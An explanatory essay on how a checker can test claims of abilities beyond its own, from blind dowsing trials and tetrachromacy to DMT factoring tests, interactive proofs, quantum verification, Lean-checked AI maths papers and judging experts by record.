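Dowsers say that a rod or twig moves in their hands when they walk over underground water, and many can point to working wells they found this way. But Norton (2020) relates in *Dowsing* that critics have long replied that water often lies under acres or miles of ground, so a well dug almost anywhere would reach it. Where that is so, a successful well is about as likely whether or not the dowser can sense water, which means its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

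In the late 1980s the German government paid for a better test near Munich, which McGill University's *Dowsing* describes. On the ground floor of a barn, the experimenters ran water through a short pipe on a wagon, which they could move along a 10-metre line. A computer picked the position at random. On the floor above, the dowser walked along a matching line and marked where he thought the pipe was. Neither he nor the researcher beside him knew its position. A professional magician had inspected the arrangements. The team reported 843 trials by 43 dowsers.

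The experimenters announced a success. Betz (1999), in *Dowsing Successful*, defended it with a p-value of 0.0007, meaning that guessing would do at least as well only 7 times in 10,000. Enright (1995), in *Water dowsing*, examined the same data and found no persuasive evidence of a reproducible skill. He found no error in the arithmetic but, according to Betz, objected that the team had tailored its analysis after seeing the results.

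The p-value of 7 in 10,000 applies to one scoring method, fixed in advance. But the 843 marks can be scored in many ways. If analysts choose a method after seeing the marks, they will probably find one that makes the results look impressive, and that can be enough to invalidate the p-value. For example, some dowsers' marks clustered at the mirror image of the pipe's position, on the opposite side of the middle of the line. One later analysis included this as an effect, though a landowner looking for a well would count those marks as misses.

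The best single run, of ten trials, had a 0.2 per cent probability of arising by chance. But if all the runs were about ten trials long, there were about 84 of them, and the chance that at least one would look that good by luck is about 15 per cent. Betz added that the same man's 40 trials together were still significant at the 5 per cent level, but about two of 43 guessers would be expected to do as well by chance. The McGill article reports that six dowsers did very well in one series and that none of them could repeat it.

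Enright also claimed that even the six best dowsers would have done better by pointing to the middle of the line every time. Betz thought this contradicted Enright's other claim, that the dowsers were only guessing, since pointing to the middle is a kind of guessing too. The two claims are consistent if people are scored by their average distance from the pipe. On a 10-metre line, someone who knows nothing about where the pipe is will miss by 3.33 metres on average if they point at random, but by 2.5 metres if they always point to the middle. Dowsers could therefore beat random pointing just by avoiding the ends of the line.

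The two men also disagreed about how the dowsers were chosen. Norton and McGill say the 43 were the most promising of about 500 dowsers. Betz denied that his team had chosen them by preliminary tests. Enright quoted the project's final report, which says the project left out about 400 people from the pilot studies, though he admitted he couldn't show that they had done badly.

Whoever is right about that, Betz himself called the individual hit rate "exceedingly small". Even on the most favorable reading of the barn trials, no dowser showed that he could tell a farmer where to dig, which is what dowsers claim to do.

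### Looking for a fourth kind of colour

Most people have three kinds of cone, the light-sensitive cells that give us colour vision. About 12 per cent of women carry a gene for a mild colour deficiency on one of their two X chromosomes. Each cone uses only one of the two chromosomes, so these women should have four kinds, though their brains may not use the fourth. According to Discover, a woman who did see extra colours might not know it, because she has never experienced anyone else's vision.

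Jordan, Deeb and colleagues (2010), in *The dimensionality of color vision in carriers of anomalous trichromacy*, used coloured lights to run a version of the two-ball test for a difference that the experimenters couldn't see. A pure orange light and a mixture of red and green look identical to a person with three kinds of cone if the mixture and the brightness are right, because both affect those cones in the same way. A fourth kind of cone could respond to them differently.

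In the usual clinical test, people judge whether two such lights match. Someone may reject a match out of fussiness, so Jordan and colleagues instead showed three brief flashes, two of orange and one of the mixture, and asked which was the odd one out. They tried 90 combinations of mixture and brightness, three times each. To stop people from using other cues, they played white noise through headphones to drown out the shutters and put a flickering mask around the edge of the disc, where the eye's optics might have revealed the mixture. They also tested 22 people who weren't carriers.

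Of the 25 carriers who took this test, 24 were confused by much the same mixtures as everybody else. The remaining woman, known as cDa29, made no errors and answered faster than the others, and she did it again two months later. An ordinary person who had to guess on only three of the 90 combinations would have a one in three chance on each of nine trials, and would get all nine right by luck about once in 20,000 attempts. Even with 25 women trying, the chance that one would manage it is only about 1 in 800.

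A second test used painted discs. The team had worked out that two sets of paints would look alike to people with normal vision but different to men with the mild deficiency. None of the 16 people in the comparison group separated the sets, but six of the ten colour-deficient sons did, even though their sight fails the ordinary tests. Four of the nine mothers tested, including cDa29, also showed signs of seeing the difference, but the other three had made the usual mistakes with the lights.

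Her genes fit the result, since they should give her three well-separated pigments for longer wavelengths as well as the usual one for blue. But another carrier had nearly the same spacing and showed no unusual ability, so a checker who looked only at DNA would have wrongly credited that carrier with it too. A later review, *Tetrachromacy*, describes cDa29 as the strongest candidate so far.

Some doubt remains about how she does it. Her retina might be a patchwork, with the normal cones dominating in some places and the unusual ones in others. If so, she wouldn't have four-colour vision at any one spot. The team asked her whether the disc looked patchy, and she said no. This part of the case therefore depends on her report of her own experience, which the team couldn't check with the flashes.

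### When the answer key is wrong

Joy Milne, a Scottish nurse, noticed a change in her husband's smell some time before doctors diagnosed him with Parkinson's disease. The review *Detection of Volatile Organic Compounds as an emerging strategy for Parkinson’s disease* recounts that researchers later gave her T-shirts worn by patients and by healthy people, without telling her which were which. Press reports gave the number as twelve, six of them from patients. Her only apparent mistake was to identify one of the healthy people as having Parkinson's, and doctors diagnosed that person with the disease soon afterwards.

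Someone guessing would get at least 11 out of 12 right about once in 315 attempts, and all 12 once in 4,096. So Milne's score was good evidence even before the correction to the answer key. The correction strengthens that evidence and suggests she could detect the disease before doctors could. A checker who required a perfect score would have wrongly failed her before the correction.

It would be risky, though, to forgive a claimant's apparent errors whenever they later turn out to be correct. If doctors follow up only the seemingly healthy people she called ill, her score can go up but never down. They should follow up everyone in the test, including those she called healthy, without knowing what she said about any of them.

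Chemists then looked for what Milne was smelling. *Metabolomics of sebum reveals lipid dysregulation in Parkinson's disease* (Sinclair, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021), which Milne co-authored, reported disturbed lipids in patients' sebum, the oily substance that skin produces. A later study, *Classification of Parkinson's disease and isolated REM sleep behaviour disorder*, compared sebum from 46 patients, 28 healthy people and 9 people with a sleep disorder that often precedes Parkinson's. For 55 chemical features, people with the sleep disorder fell between the other two groups, as one would expect if the smell develops with the disease.

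The same study included a smell test of the nine samples, which identified three as Parkinson's. Two of those three people later showed symptoms. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because even if none of the other six developed symptoms, a random choice of three people would include both cases one time in twelve.

The chemical analysis helps a checker more than another T-shirt test would. If a machine can measure the substances, anyone can use it to check for them without relying on Milne's sense of smell.

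### From performance to mechanism

Naturalists took nearly 150 years to get this far with bats. In 1793 the Italian priest and naturalist Lazzaro Spallanzani noticed that an owl blundered into things when his candle went out, while bats flew easily. He blinded some bats and found that they still avoided threads hung across a room. Louis Jurine, a surgeon in Geneva, then plugged bats' ears, and they flew into things. Spallanzani checked this by fitting tiny tubes into their ears. The bats flew well when the tubes were open and badly when he blocked them, so the loss of hearing mattered, not the irritation of having something in the ear. Pfungst's comparison of trials with the blinders on followed the same logic.

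The bats seemed to fly in silence, so it was unclear what they could be hearing. The anatomist Georges Cuvier thought that they felt their way with their wings, and most naturalists agreed with him for over a century. In 1938 Donald Griffin, a student at Harvard, took some bats to the physicist George Pierce, who had built a device for detecting sounds too high for human ears, and it picked up the bats' calls. Griffin and Robert Galambos then flew bats through rows of hanging wires and found that they hit many more when they couldn't hear, and also when they couldn't open their mouths. The bats were finding the wires by the echoes of their own calls, an ability Griffin named echolocation.

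Spallanzani's evidence showed that bats had an unfamiliar way of avoiding obstacles. Griffin's showed that it was echolocation, which let people work out where it should fail and what else it might do. Griffin's evidence also makes similar claims easier to believe, so a zoologist who now suspects that another animal echolocates can start with much better odds than 1 in 1,000.

Searching for the channel can also reveal an ordinary cause for a supposed power, as it did with Hans. In 1853 Michael Faraday investigated séances at which tables moved under people's hands although nobody seemed to push them. Norton describes how Faraday put stacks of cardboard between the hands and the table, designed to shift one way if the table moved first and the other way if the hands did. He found that the hands moved first. People can make small movements without intending to, which also explains how an honest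 dowser can feel the rod turn by itself.

If nobody can think of a channel through which a power might work, that is some evidence against the power, but it can be weak evidence. In 1794 nobody could have explained how a silent animal might use its ears to avoid a thread, yet Spallanzani's bats passed their tests. Dowsing failed its trials, and physics has no known force from underground water that could turn a twig. Norton thinks these two findings strengthen each other, because the trials rule out the possibility that physicists overlooked something, and the physics makes it less likely that dowsing would have worked under slightly different conditions.

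### When a failure means little

A claimant with a real ability can fail a badly designed test. Nunez could see, but his judges asked him what was happening behind walls. Using an ordinary computer screen to find women like cDa29 would be a less obvious mistake of the same kind. The test requires two different mixtures of light that look the same to a person with normal vision. A screen can't show such a pair, because it mixes all its colours from three lights and only one mixture produces each colour that person sees. Distance can also hide an ability. Hans read head movements accurately from up to three and a half metres away but got nothing right beyond four and a half. If Pfungst had tested him only from across the yard, he would have missed this ability.

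A checker can guard against this by asking the claimant beforehand what the power can do, and by running an open trial first, in which the claimant knows the answer and can confirm that everything feels right. Dowsers tend to do very well in open trials. If the rod dips over a pipe when the dowser knows where it is but not when he doesn't, he can't plausibly attribute the failure to the pipe.

Claimants often blame the conditions when they fail. According to The NESS's *Dowsing in Connecticut*, dowsers attribute failures to vague questions or to sceptics standing nearby. Another dowser in the German tests said that "energetic disturbances" kept him from working indoors. The testers moved outside and let him choose the ground himself, a patch of lawn that he said contained exactly one vein of water. They marked the vein before blindfolding him.

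Complaints that a test disturbs the ability are sometimes justified. A nervous person may well do worse in front of a committee, and a bat with a sore ear may fly badly. The checker needs to compare trials that are equally disturbing and differ only in whether the answer is hidden. Pfungst alternated trials in which the questioner knew the number with trials in which he didn't, so Hans faced the same people and the same disturbance in both. The researchers in charge of the Munich trials believed in dowsing, so the dowsers had friendly company too.

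A claimant can still say that the power disappears whenever someone takes proper precautions against cheating, however kindly they do it, and this might be true. But a trick would also stop working under those precautions, and both would return when the checker relaxed them. Each possible result is then as likely if the power is real as if it is a trick, so the test doesn't change Victor's odds.

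## Answers that are hard to find but easy to check

Victor's test of Peggy's colour vision could convince him but hardly anyone else, whereas some answers convince people who weren't present. If someone says that 23,467 is 31 times 757, anyone can check it with a pencil, no matter who found the two numbers or how.

Finding the two prime factors of a large number takes longer than multiplying them. For numbers of many hundreds of digits, the difference is so large that a common form of encryption depends on it. A computer can multiply the factors in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a method by which an ordinary computer could recover them in a lifetime. Epoch AI's *Improve the Best-known Classical Factorization Algorithms* poses the search for a faster method as an open problem. An automatic verifier gives a program up to 20 numbers and 30 minutes, and reads the two prime factors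 from the last line of the program's output. The verifier can check them without any account of how the program found them. A claimant with a far stronger mind than ours, or with access to one, could prove that claim in the same way.

### Asking the beings for a factor

Some people who take the psychedelic drug DMT (N,N-dimethyltryptamine) report that they entered another world and met intelligent beings, and many are convinced afterwards that the beings were real. *A Methodology for Studying Various Interpretations of the N,N-dimethyltryptamine-Induced Alternate Reality* (Rodriguez, 2006; published in a journal in 2007) suggests a way to find out. The traveller memorises a number that she can't factor, asks the beings for one of its prime factors, and reports the answer when she returns. (A prime is a number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide evenly.) If the number is the product of two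 primes, she needs only one of them, because dividing the number by it gives the other.

Rodriguez wanted to decide between three interpretations of the drug world:

- It is an inconsistent hallucination, which the brain makes up afresh each time.
- It is a consistent subjective reality. One person may return to the same beings and take up the same conversation, but nobody else can go there.
- It is an objective reality, which exists whether or not anyone is visiting, and everyone who takes the drug visits the same one.

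If the beings come from the traveller's expectations, people who have never heard of them shouldn't meet any. Rodriguez thought the psychiatrist Rick Strassman had already answered this in the early 1990s, when about a fifth of his 60 volunteers reported such encounters. But Rodriguez also describes those volunteers as people with experience of DMT or similar drugs, so they may well have known what to expect. Even if a fifth of complete novices reported such encounters, that would show only that the drug produces them, and they could still be hallucinations.

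The factoring test is meant to go further. In the simplest version, the traveller asks the beings to factor a number and they answer. To show that their world persists while she is away, she can ask them to keep the answer until her next visit. To show that other people visit the same world, one traveller can give the beings a number that nobody else knows, and a second traveller can later ask them for one of its factors.

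Rodriguez's own example, 23,467, is far too easy to factor. Someone who divides it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes finds the factor 31 on the eleventh try. He wanted a problem that no ordinary person could solve alone, but also a number short enough to remember under the drug, and those aims conflict. In the version with two visits, the traveller could work out the answer at home between them.

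At least one person has tried such a test. *Testing the Spirits* (Singing to the Plants, 2007) relates that James Kent, a former magazine editor who doubted that the beings exist, asked one for a prime factor of 23,788. It showed him an undulating Twinkie on a rotating lotus. The number was a poor choice because it is even, so Kent could have found the factor 2 himself.

### A number whose factors nobody knows

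In *DMT Factoring Experiment Cost Estimate*, the writer Gwern Branwen worked out what a convincing version of the experiment would involve. In 2009 a team had factored a 232-digit number using about 2,000 years of processor time, spread over many machines. Google has millions of processors, so a sceptic could suspect that someone with enough computers had factored a number that size. Branwen therefore suggested using a number with at least 800 digits.

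A trained person can memorise 800 digits in about an hour. Memorising the answer is harder, because it will also run to hundreds of digits and the traveller has to do it while drugged. As a fallback, Branwen considered a 400-digit number with a factor of about 200 digits. In 2015 the record for memorising digits read aloud at one per second was 456, so a champion might be able to memorise the factor.

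The number's origin matters as much as its length. Branwen calls the RSA numbers, which a security company published as a challenge to codebreakers, useless for this purpose. If a traveller came back with the factors of one, it would be much more likely that somebody had stolen the answer than that she had got it from beings in another world. The experimenters can't multiply two large primes themselves either, because they would then know the answer and she might have got it from them.

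Branwen's remedy is a "nothing-up-my-sleeve number", the cryptographers' term for a number that comes from a public rule with no room for choice, such as taking the digits of pi from an agreed starting point. Nobody can have built it out of primes they already knew. It might happen to be prime or have a small factor, but a computer can quickly tell that a number isn't prime without finding a factor. The experimenters can therefore move along the digits until they reach a non-prime number for which a long search has found no factors.

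Suppose a traveller returns with a 200-digit prime that divides such a number. The traveller couldn't have guessed it, and no known answer could have leaked. But the beings aren't the only possible source. A government might have a secret method, or the drug might have given the traveller's own brain new powers. Rodriguez conceded the last possibility. *Break Out of the Simulation Day*, a 2019 post on the blog Qualia Computing, also warns that anyone who sets the beings a moderately hard problem may instead discover a new use for the drugged brain. According to the post, a being that factored a 3,000-digit number in ten seconds would be enough evidence to accept that the beings exist.

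That would be a reasonable bet, but it rests on what we think brains can't do, since the answer is equally correct whoever found it. The version with two travellers helps more. If they have no contact and only the first knows the number, superhuman arithmetic alone can't explain how the second came back with a factor, because the drug would also have to supply telepathy.

### When the beings won't answer

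Rodriguez said that a single success would settle the matter, but he offered many more explanations for a failure. The traveller may be too confused to ask, the message may not get through, or the beings may not use base-ten numbers or care about primes.

Branwen asked what ten unanswered requests would show. If we start by treating every answering rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, the 95 per cent interval after those ten requests runs from 0 to 28 per cent, so the beings might still answer one request in four. Bringing the top of the interval down to 3 per cent would take about 120 unanswered requests in a row.

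That interval concerns how often the beings answer. How much the silence lowers the odds that they exist depends on how often they would answer if they did exist. If they would answer half the time, ten silences in a row have a probability of about 1 in 1,000, and the odds fall by a factor of about 1,000. If they would answer one request in ten, the probability is 35 per cent, and the odds fall only to about a third of what they were. If they would never answer, the odds don't change. So a believer who wants the test to count has to commit to a rate before the first trip.

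Scott Alexander's comic story *Universal Love, Said The Cactus Person*, published on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2015, is based on this problem. The narrator takes DMT, meets a cactus person and a big green bat, and asks them for the two prime factors of a 100-digit number. They reply "universal love" and "transcendent joy". The narrator argues that if they give him the factors, people will believe in them, flock to hear them and learn to love one another. They refuse, and the bat compares him to a driver who has forgotten that he can leave his car and keeps asking a sage which dashboard button will get him out. He says he can't get out of the car until the bat factors the number, and the bat won't factor it until he gets out.

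He wakes up in his own vomit without the factors. In the last lines of Alexander's story, the cactus person asks the bat if it got a certain pair of 50-digit numbers, which are the correct factors, and the bat says it did.

The narrator's test is therefore incomplete in the technical sense, since a true claim has failed it. But he never hears that last exchange, and he would have seen the same things if his brain had made up a bat that couldn't do the sum. His argument about spreading love makes the refusal some evidence against beings who want more love in the world and reason as he does, because they would probably have helped. But the bat makes plain that it doesn't reason that way.

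Cryptographers may recognize the narrator's number as RSA-100, which a mathematician factored in 1991. If the bat had relented and given him the factors, he might have been astonished, but everyone else would have assumed he had looked them up.

### Hidden colours, borrowed words and foreign rhythms

In 2026 the neurobiologist Andrew Gallimore, the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and the mathematician Niffe Hermansson proposed new tests in the preprint *Traces of the Other*. They start from Hoffman's theory of "conscious realism", which holds that reality consists of interacting conscious agents and that the physical world is something like the icons on a computer screen. They suggest that evolution has tuned people to notice only a few of these agents, and that DMT might disturb this tuning enough for people to notice others.

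The Debrief's *DMT Users Have Described Encounters with Non-Human Intelligences for Decades* describes two of the experiments. In the first, a computer in a sealed room shows either blue or yellow at random, and the traveller tries to learn the colour from a being. According to Ziua News' *Universuri paralele. Sunt entitățile DMT reale?* (2026), the experimenter doesn't know the colour either. In the second, two travellers are isolated from each other, and one tries to send the other a random word through a being they both meet. Gallimore calls this "deposit and retrieval" in Nautilus' *Turning the Psychedelic Experience into a Math Problem* (2026).

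Both are blind tests like Victor's, and they are much easier for the traveller than factoring because she has to remember one word or one colour instead of 200 digits. But she can succeed by luck, so the experimenters need many trials. If a being conveyed the right colour only 60 per cent of the time, 400 trials would yield about 240 correct answers, and a guesser would do that well less than once in 10,000 attempts. Success would show that information had reached the traveller by some unknown route, but not that a being had carried it, since clairvoyance like Norman's would give the same score. Rodriguez preferred a sum to a stored word partly for this reason.

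The researchers acknowledge, as The Debrief reports, that they can't guarantee the beings' cooperation, that they must rely on subjective reports and that expectation bias is hard to rule out. They still treat hallucination as the default explanation, and the preprint had not been peer reviewed when it appeared. Gallimore told Nautilus that he doesn't expect "one big mic drop experiment". These caveats are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim in Trace Institute's *Traces of the Other*, a page from Hoffman's own organisation, that the programme's predictions can falsify the hypothesis. A hundred wrong colours would refute the hypothesis that there are beings who can see the screen and want to help. But unless the researchers say beforehand how often the beings should cooperate, a defender can always attribute the wrong answers to a lack of cooperation.

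Their reasons for taking the hypothesis seriously are also weaker than they look. One is that their theory predicts what travellers report: worlds with extra dimensions, overwhelming complexity and beings that act on their own. But they already knew the reports when they derived those predictions. The other is the strangeness of the experience. Gallimore compares a brain that suddenly builds alien worlds to a five-year-old who suddenly speaks an obscure foreign dialect fluently. We'd be amazed by that child because a native speaker could confirm that the words were right. Nobody can do that for the alien worlds, so we can't tell whether the brain has got anything right.

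*Break Out of the Simulation Day* proposes a different test, based on some travellers' reports that beings seize their limbs and jerk them about. Each brain has its own natural rhythms, and an outside force pushing on it might leave rhythms that the brain could not produce alone. One could look for these in brain recordings, though the author doesn't expect to find any. The test doesn't need the beings' cooperation, but reading the result requires a complete list of the rhythms a drugged brain can produce, which no one has. A sceptic could always object that the list was too short, but could not make a similar objection when the test is whether one number divides another.

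### Claims with no short answer to show

Most claims don't come with anything as easy to check as a pair of factors. A claimant can prove that a large logic puzzle has a solution by showing one. But to prove that the puzzle has no solution, the claimant might have to go through every possible arrangement, and a puzzle with 100 yes-or-no choices has more than 10^30 of them. A weak checker couldn't read a list that long, let alone verify it.

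In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) also let the checker ask questions and choose them at random. The two-ball test is a toy example of the interactive proofs they defined. The claimant may have unlimited computing power, but the checker must finish in a reasonable time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. The exchange must be complete, and it must be sound however clever the claimant is.

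A great deal can be checked this way. Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that interactive proofs cover exactly the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out who wins from a given position in the board game Hex, with perfect play, on a board of any size. A being that had mastered Hex could convince a mediocre player that White cannot win against perfect play, even though the player could never follow all the variations. The player wouldn't have to trust the being's character or its record in other games.

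### A sum checked at one point

The core of Shamir's proof is a method called the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan had devised shortly before. It lets a claimant prove that it has added up a huge list of numbers correctly, and a small example shows every step. Take the formula

g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3

and add up its values for all four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1. Both sides work modulo 101, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. The claimant says that the total is 16.

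1. The claimant adds up the two cases y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x open. This gives (x + 3) + (3x + 3), so it sends the formula 4x + 6.
2. The checker tries x = 0 and x = 1 in that formula and gets 6 + 10 = 16. This agrees with the claim, though the claimant could have made the formula up.
3. He picks a number from 0 to 100 at random, say x = 5. The formula gives 26. The claimant is now committed to saying that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 26.
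4. The claimant sends 10y + 8 as its formula for g(5, y). The checker tries y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 8 + 18 = 26, as he should.
5. He picks y = 7 at random, and the new formula gives 78. He then goes back to the original formula and works out g(5, 7) for himself: 70 + 5 + 3 = 78. He accepts.

To see why this works, suppose the claimant says 17 instead. It can't send the honest formula 4x + 6, because that gives 16 at step 2. It has to send a different straight line, say 5x + 6, which gives 6 + 11 = 17. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, and these meet at x = 0. If the checker picks 0, the claim left to check is true and the claimant gets away with the lie. If he picks any of the other 100 numbers, it has to lie again. At x = 5 its line gives 31, while the true value is 26, so at step 4 it needs a line that gives 31. It might send 15y + 8, which meets the true line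 only at y = 0. When the checker picks 7, this line gives 113, or 12 modulo 101, which doesn't match the value of 78 he gets by working out g(5, 7) himself.

The liar therefore has two chances to be lucky, each at most 1 in 101, so a false claim survives with probability at most 2/101, or about 2 per cent. This limit holds however intelligent the liar is, provided that it can't predict the checker's choices. If it knew the checker would pick 5, it could send a line that was correct at 5 and wrong elsewhere.

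With only four numbers, the checker could more easily add them up himself. But with 50 variables, the list has more than a quadrillion entries, and the checker still needs only 50 short formulas and one calculation of his own. He can make a liar's chance of success as small as he likes by replacing 101 with a large enough prime.

The claim that a puzzle has no solution can be checked this way. If 1 stands for "yes" and 0 for "no", then "x and y" becomes x times y, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and the whole puzzle becomes a formula that equals 1 for a solution and 0 for anything else. The sum over all arrangements is the number of solutions, so a claimant who says there are none is claiming that the sum is 0. The checker can test that by working modulo a prime larger than the number of arrangements, so that a nonzero total can't become 0. Shamir extended the method to games, where the question is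 whether I have a move such that, whatever you reply, I have another move, and so on to the end.

The protocol can confirm an honest claimant's answer only if the claimant can produce the intermediate formulas, which is a lot to ask. A mind that simply *saw* that the total was 16, as some people seem to see the answers to sums, would be right but would still fail at step 1.

### An ordinary computer checks a quantum one

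Quantum computers pose this problem in practice. They store information in quantum states, and for some tasks they should be enormously faster than ordinary machines. In 1994 Peter Shor found a fast way to factor large numbers on a quantum computer, so anyone who claims to own a big one can prove it by factoring a large number, and others can check the answer by multiplying the factors. But people also want quantum computers for jobs such as working out how a molecule behaves, where the answer may be a single number that can't be checked this way. Shamir's theorem covers these computations in principle, though the claimant in his theorem may need far more computing power than a quantum computer is likely to have.

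Mahadev (2018), in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations*, found a protocol for checking a quantum computation in which the honest claimant needs only a quantum computer and the checker only an ordinary one. Earlier researchers had shown that a checker could verify such a computation by having the claimant prepare a quantum state and then measuring each part of it in one of two ways. A claimant with a wrong answer couldn't prepare a state that passed. A checker with only an ordinary computer can't make these measurements, so the claimant has to make them, and a dishonest claimant who knows which measurement is coming can invent results that pass.

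Mahadev's protocol makes the claimant commit to a quantum state before it knows how it will be tested. For each part of the state, the checker sends a scrambling function and keeps its key secret. He picks one of two types of function, depending on how he wants that part measured, and the claimant can't tell which type it has received. The claimant runs the state through the functions and sends back the outputs, which tie it to one state. The checker then tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he asks for inputs that produce those outputs, to check that the claimant followed the procedure. If it lands tails, he asks the claimant to measure what remains of the state, then uses his keys to work out from the replies what the measurements he wanted would have shown.

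All this assumes that the claimant cannot break the scrambling, which in turn assumes that a problem called learning with errors is too hard even for quantum computers. The problem is to recover a list of hidden numbers from many equations, each slightly wrong. School algebra would be enough if the equations were exact, but nobody has found a fast method that copes with the errors. Designers of new encryption rely on close relatives of this problem, though nobody has proved that no fast method exists.

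The sum-check protocol catches liars of any computing power, while Mahadev's protocol catches only those that can't solve the learning-with-errors problem. A checker could reasonably use Mahadev's protocol on a machine that human engineers built, but would be unwise to rely on it against an unfamiliar being that easily factors 100-digit numbers, since that being might also be able to solve learning with errors.

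### Proofs that a machine can read

Mathematical proofs are an old example of something hard to find and easier to check, though checking one can still take years for the few specialists who can follow it. Proof assistants such as Lean reduce this work. The author writes every definition and step in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This check requires no understanding of the idea behind the proof, and the rules are the same whether the author is an expert, an amateur or a language model.

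In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026), OpenAI published manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that many of the 722 come with Lean proofs. The collection includes a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of geometric objects. OpenAI says the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

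By 7 October the manuscripts had been public for only one day, so outside mathematicians had not had time to work through hundreds of papers. The 722 is therefore a count of claims, not of confirmed theorems. Claims with a Lean file are much easier to check, because anyone who has the file can run the kernel again. Specialists will have to read the arguments for the rest, and they can't assume that the informal papers are right because the formal ones passed. A model that writes a hundred correct Lean proofs may have discarded a thousand attempts that the kernel rejected, and nothing filters the informal papers so strictly.

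Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a human reader still has to check that the statement says what the paper claims. For example, a perfect number equals the sum of its proper divisors, meaning all its divisors except itself. The number 6 is perfect because 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Mathematicians have tried for centuries to find out whether any odd number is perfect. Suppose a Lean file mistakenly defines the sum to include the number itself. The sum for any number above 1 is then at least one too large, so no such number is "perfect". Lean will accept a correct proof of this in a few lines, under the heading "There are no odd perfect numbers greater than 1", even though the proof doesn't settle the original question.

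A checker can catch this mistake without reading the proof, by trying the definition on 6 and seeing that it gives the wrong answer. In general, he must read the final statement and every definition it depends on, which are usually much shorter than the proof, and test them on cases he knows. He should also have Lean list the axioms the proof uses, in case the author has assumed the hard part without saying so. It is safer still if he writes the statement himself before the claimant starts, because a claimant that writes both the question and the answer may drift towards questions it can answer, even without intending to deceive. For a theorem about a new and intricate object, few people may be able to say whether the definition is right.

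### Nothing to calculate at the end

The narrator of Alexander's story hopes that a factored number would make people listen to what the beings teach about love, and it probably would. But the factors would only be evidence that the beings are very good at arithmetic, which doesn't make them right about how to live.

These methods could check the teaching itself only if someone put it in a form where the exchange ends with a step the checker can do alone, as the sum-check ends when he works out g(5, 7). Nobody knows how to do this for the claim that love matters more than justice, that one string quartet is finer than another, or that the self is a dream from which one can wake. A claimant can break a moral claim into smaller ones, some of which may be ordinary facts. If the bat said that people who get out of the car become less cruel, researchers could follow those people and count their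 cruel acts. Lean could confirm that a moral conclusion follows from certain moral axioms, but someone would still have to judge the axioms, and a checker who doubts the conclusion may well doubt them too.

The bat would tell the narrator to stop asking for proofs, get out of the car and see for himself. He might come back certain, but the experience would have changed the mind he was using to judge it, and the friends he left in the car would have only his word for it.

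## Judging a claimant by its record and by who agrees with it

People who rely on an expert rarely get a factor to multiply or a proof to run. A patient whose two doctors recommend opposite treatments has to choose between them, although she can't judge the medicine. Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert must be blind, because she lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman agreed that she usually lacks them, but replied that she can have reasons of her own for thinking that one expert's are better. He listed five places to look for them:

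- the arguments the two experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the two by people who can judge expertise, including degrees and other credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- their past records

She doesn't need the expert's training to use any of these sources of evidence, so a checker could try the same ones on a clairvoyant or a language model.

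### Listening to an argument one can't follow

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the expert's field and the layperson can't tell from her own knowledge whether it is true. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and she may be able to assess them. She may not understand an esoteric statement, but often she does and still can't assess it, as when a doctor says that a drug doubles the risk of a stroke. Experts build their arguments largely from esoteric statements, and even a layperson who accepts them all may not know how strongly they support the conclusion.

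She can still watch how the argument goes. If one doctor answers every objection while the other repeatedly leaves some unanswered, Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first knows more, since greater knowledge would explain the difference. He puts less weight on quick, smooth replies, because a coached witness can give those too.

Thomas Grundmann doubts that performance in argument carries much weight, and points out in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* that a quack may argue as fluently as a real expert. The patient could count only good objections, but she would have to know which ones are good. Goldman's test probably works best for exposing people who know little, since an impostor soon runs out of answers when a real doctor questions him. It helps much less in choosing between two well-informed people who have prepared.

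Avitabile and Demichelis (2024), in *Expanding epistemic public trust*, suggest also considering whether an expert helps or hinders public discussion. A layperson can often see this for herself, although a patient charlatan can welcome questions too.

Interests are sometimes easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those that drug companies paid for. Companies may fund more studies of drugs they already expect to succeed, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Still, company-funded reports so rarely criticise the drug that a reader learns little when one doesn't, and more when one does.

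### Waiting for the eclipse

Goldman thought that experts' past records might be the best evidence of all, but a layperson has to judge those records without already knowing the right answers. He replied that a statement is esoteric only from a particular position, and people's positions change. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to check by looking up.

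If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, a layperson can infer that he has some source of knowledge that she lacks, even if she never learns what it is. She can also judge an engineer's repair without knowing what was wrong with her air conditioner, by feeling whether it now blows cold air. Luck is an especially poor explanation for success when there were many possible answers, as when a doctor picks an effective medicine out of tens of thousands. Once the layperson has identified a few real experts, she can give some credit to people they have trained or recommended.

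A track record is limited evidence even when someone can check the claimant's answers. Grundmann notes that historians and philosophers make few predictions, and that many scientific predictions come true only in laboratories, where a layperson wouldn't understand the result. An expert's public claims may also be a misleading sample of their beliefs. Huang observes in *Track Records* that experts may prefer to share their controversial beliefs because nobody is interested in the established ones. A top scientist who attempts only very hard problems could also have a worse record than a mediocre colleague.

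### From footpaths to cliffs

How far should a good record carry over to questions the checker can't check? Let r be the claimant's accuracy on the checked questions, t the chance that the same competence covers the unchecked ones, and b the accuracy to expect there if it doesn't. Then

credence in the new answer = tr + (1 − t)b

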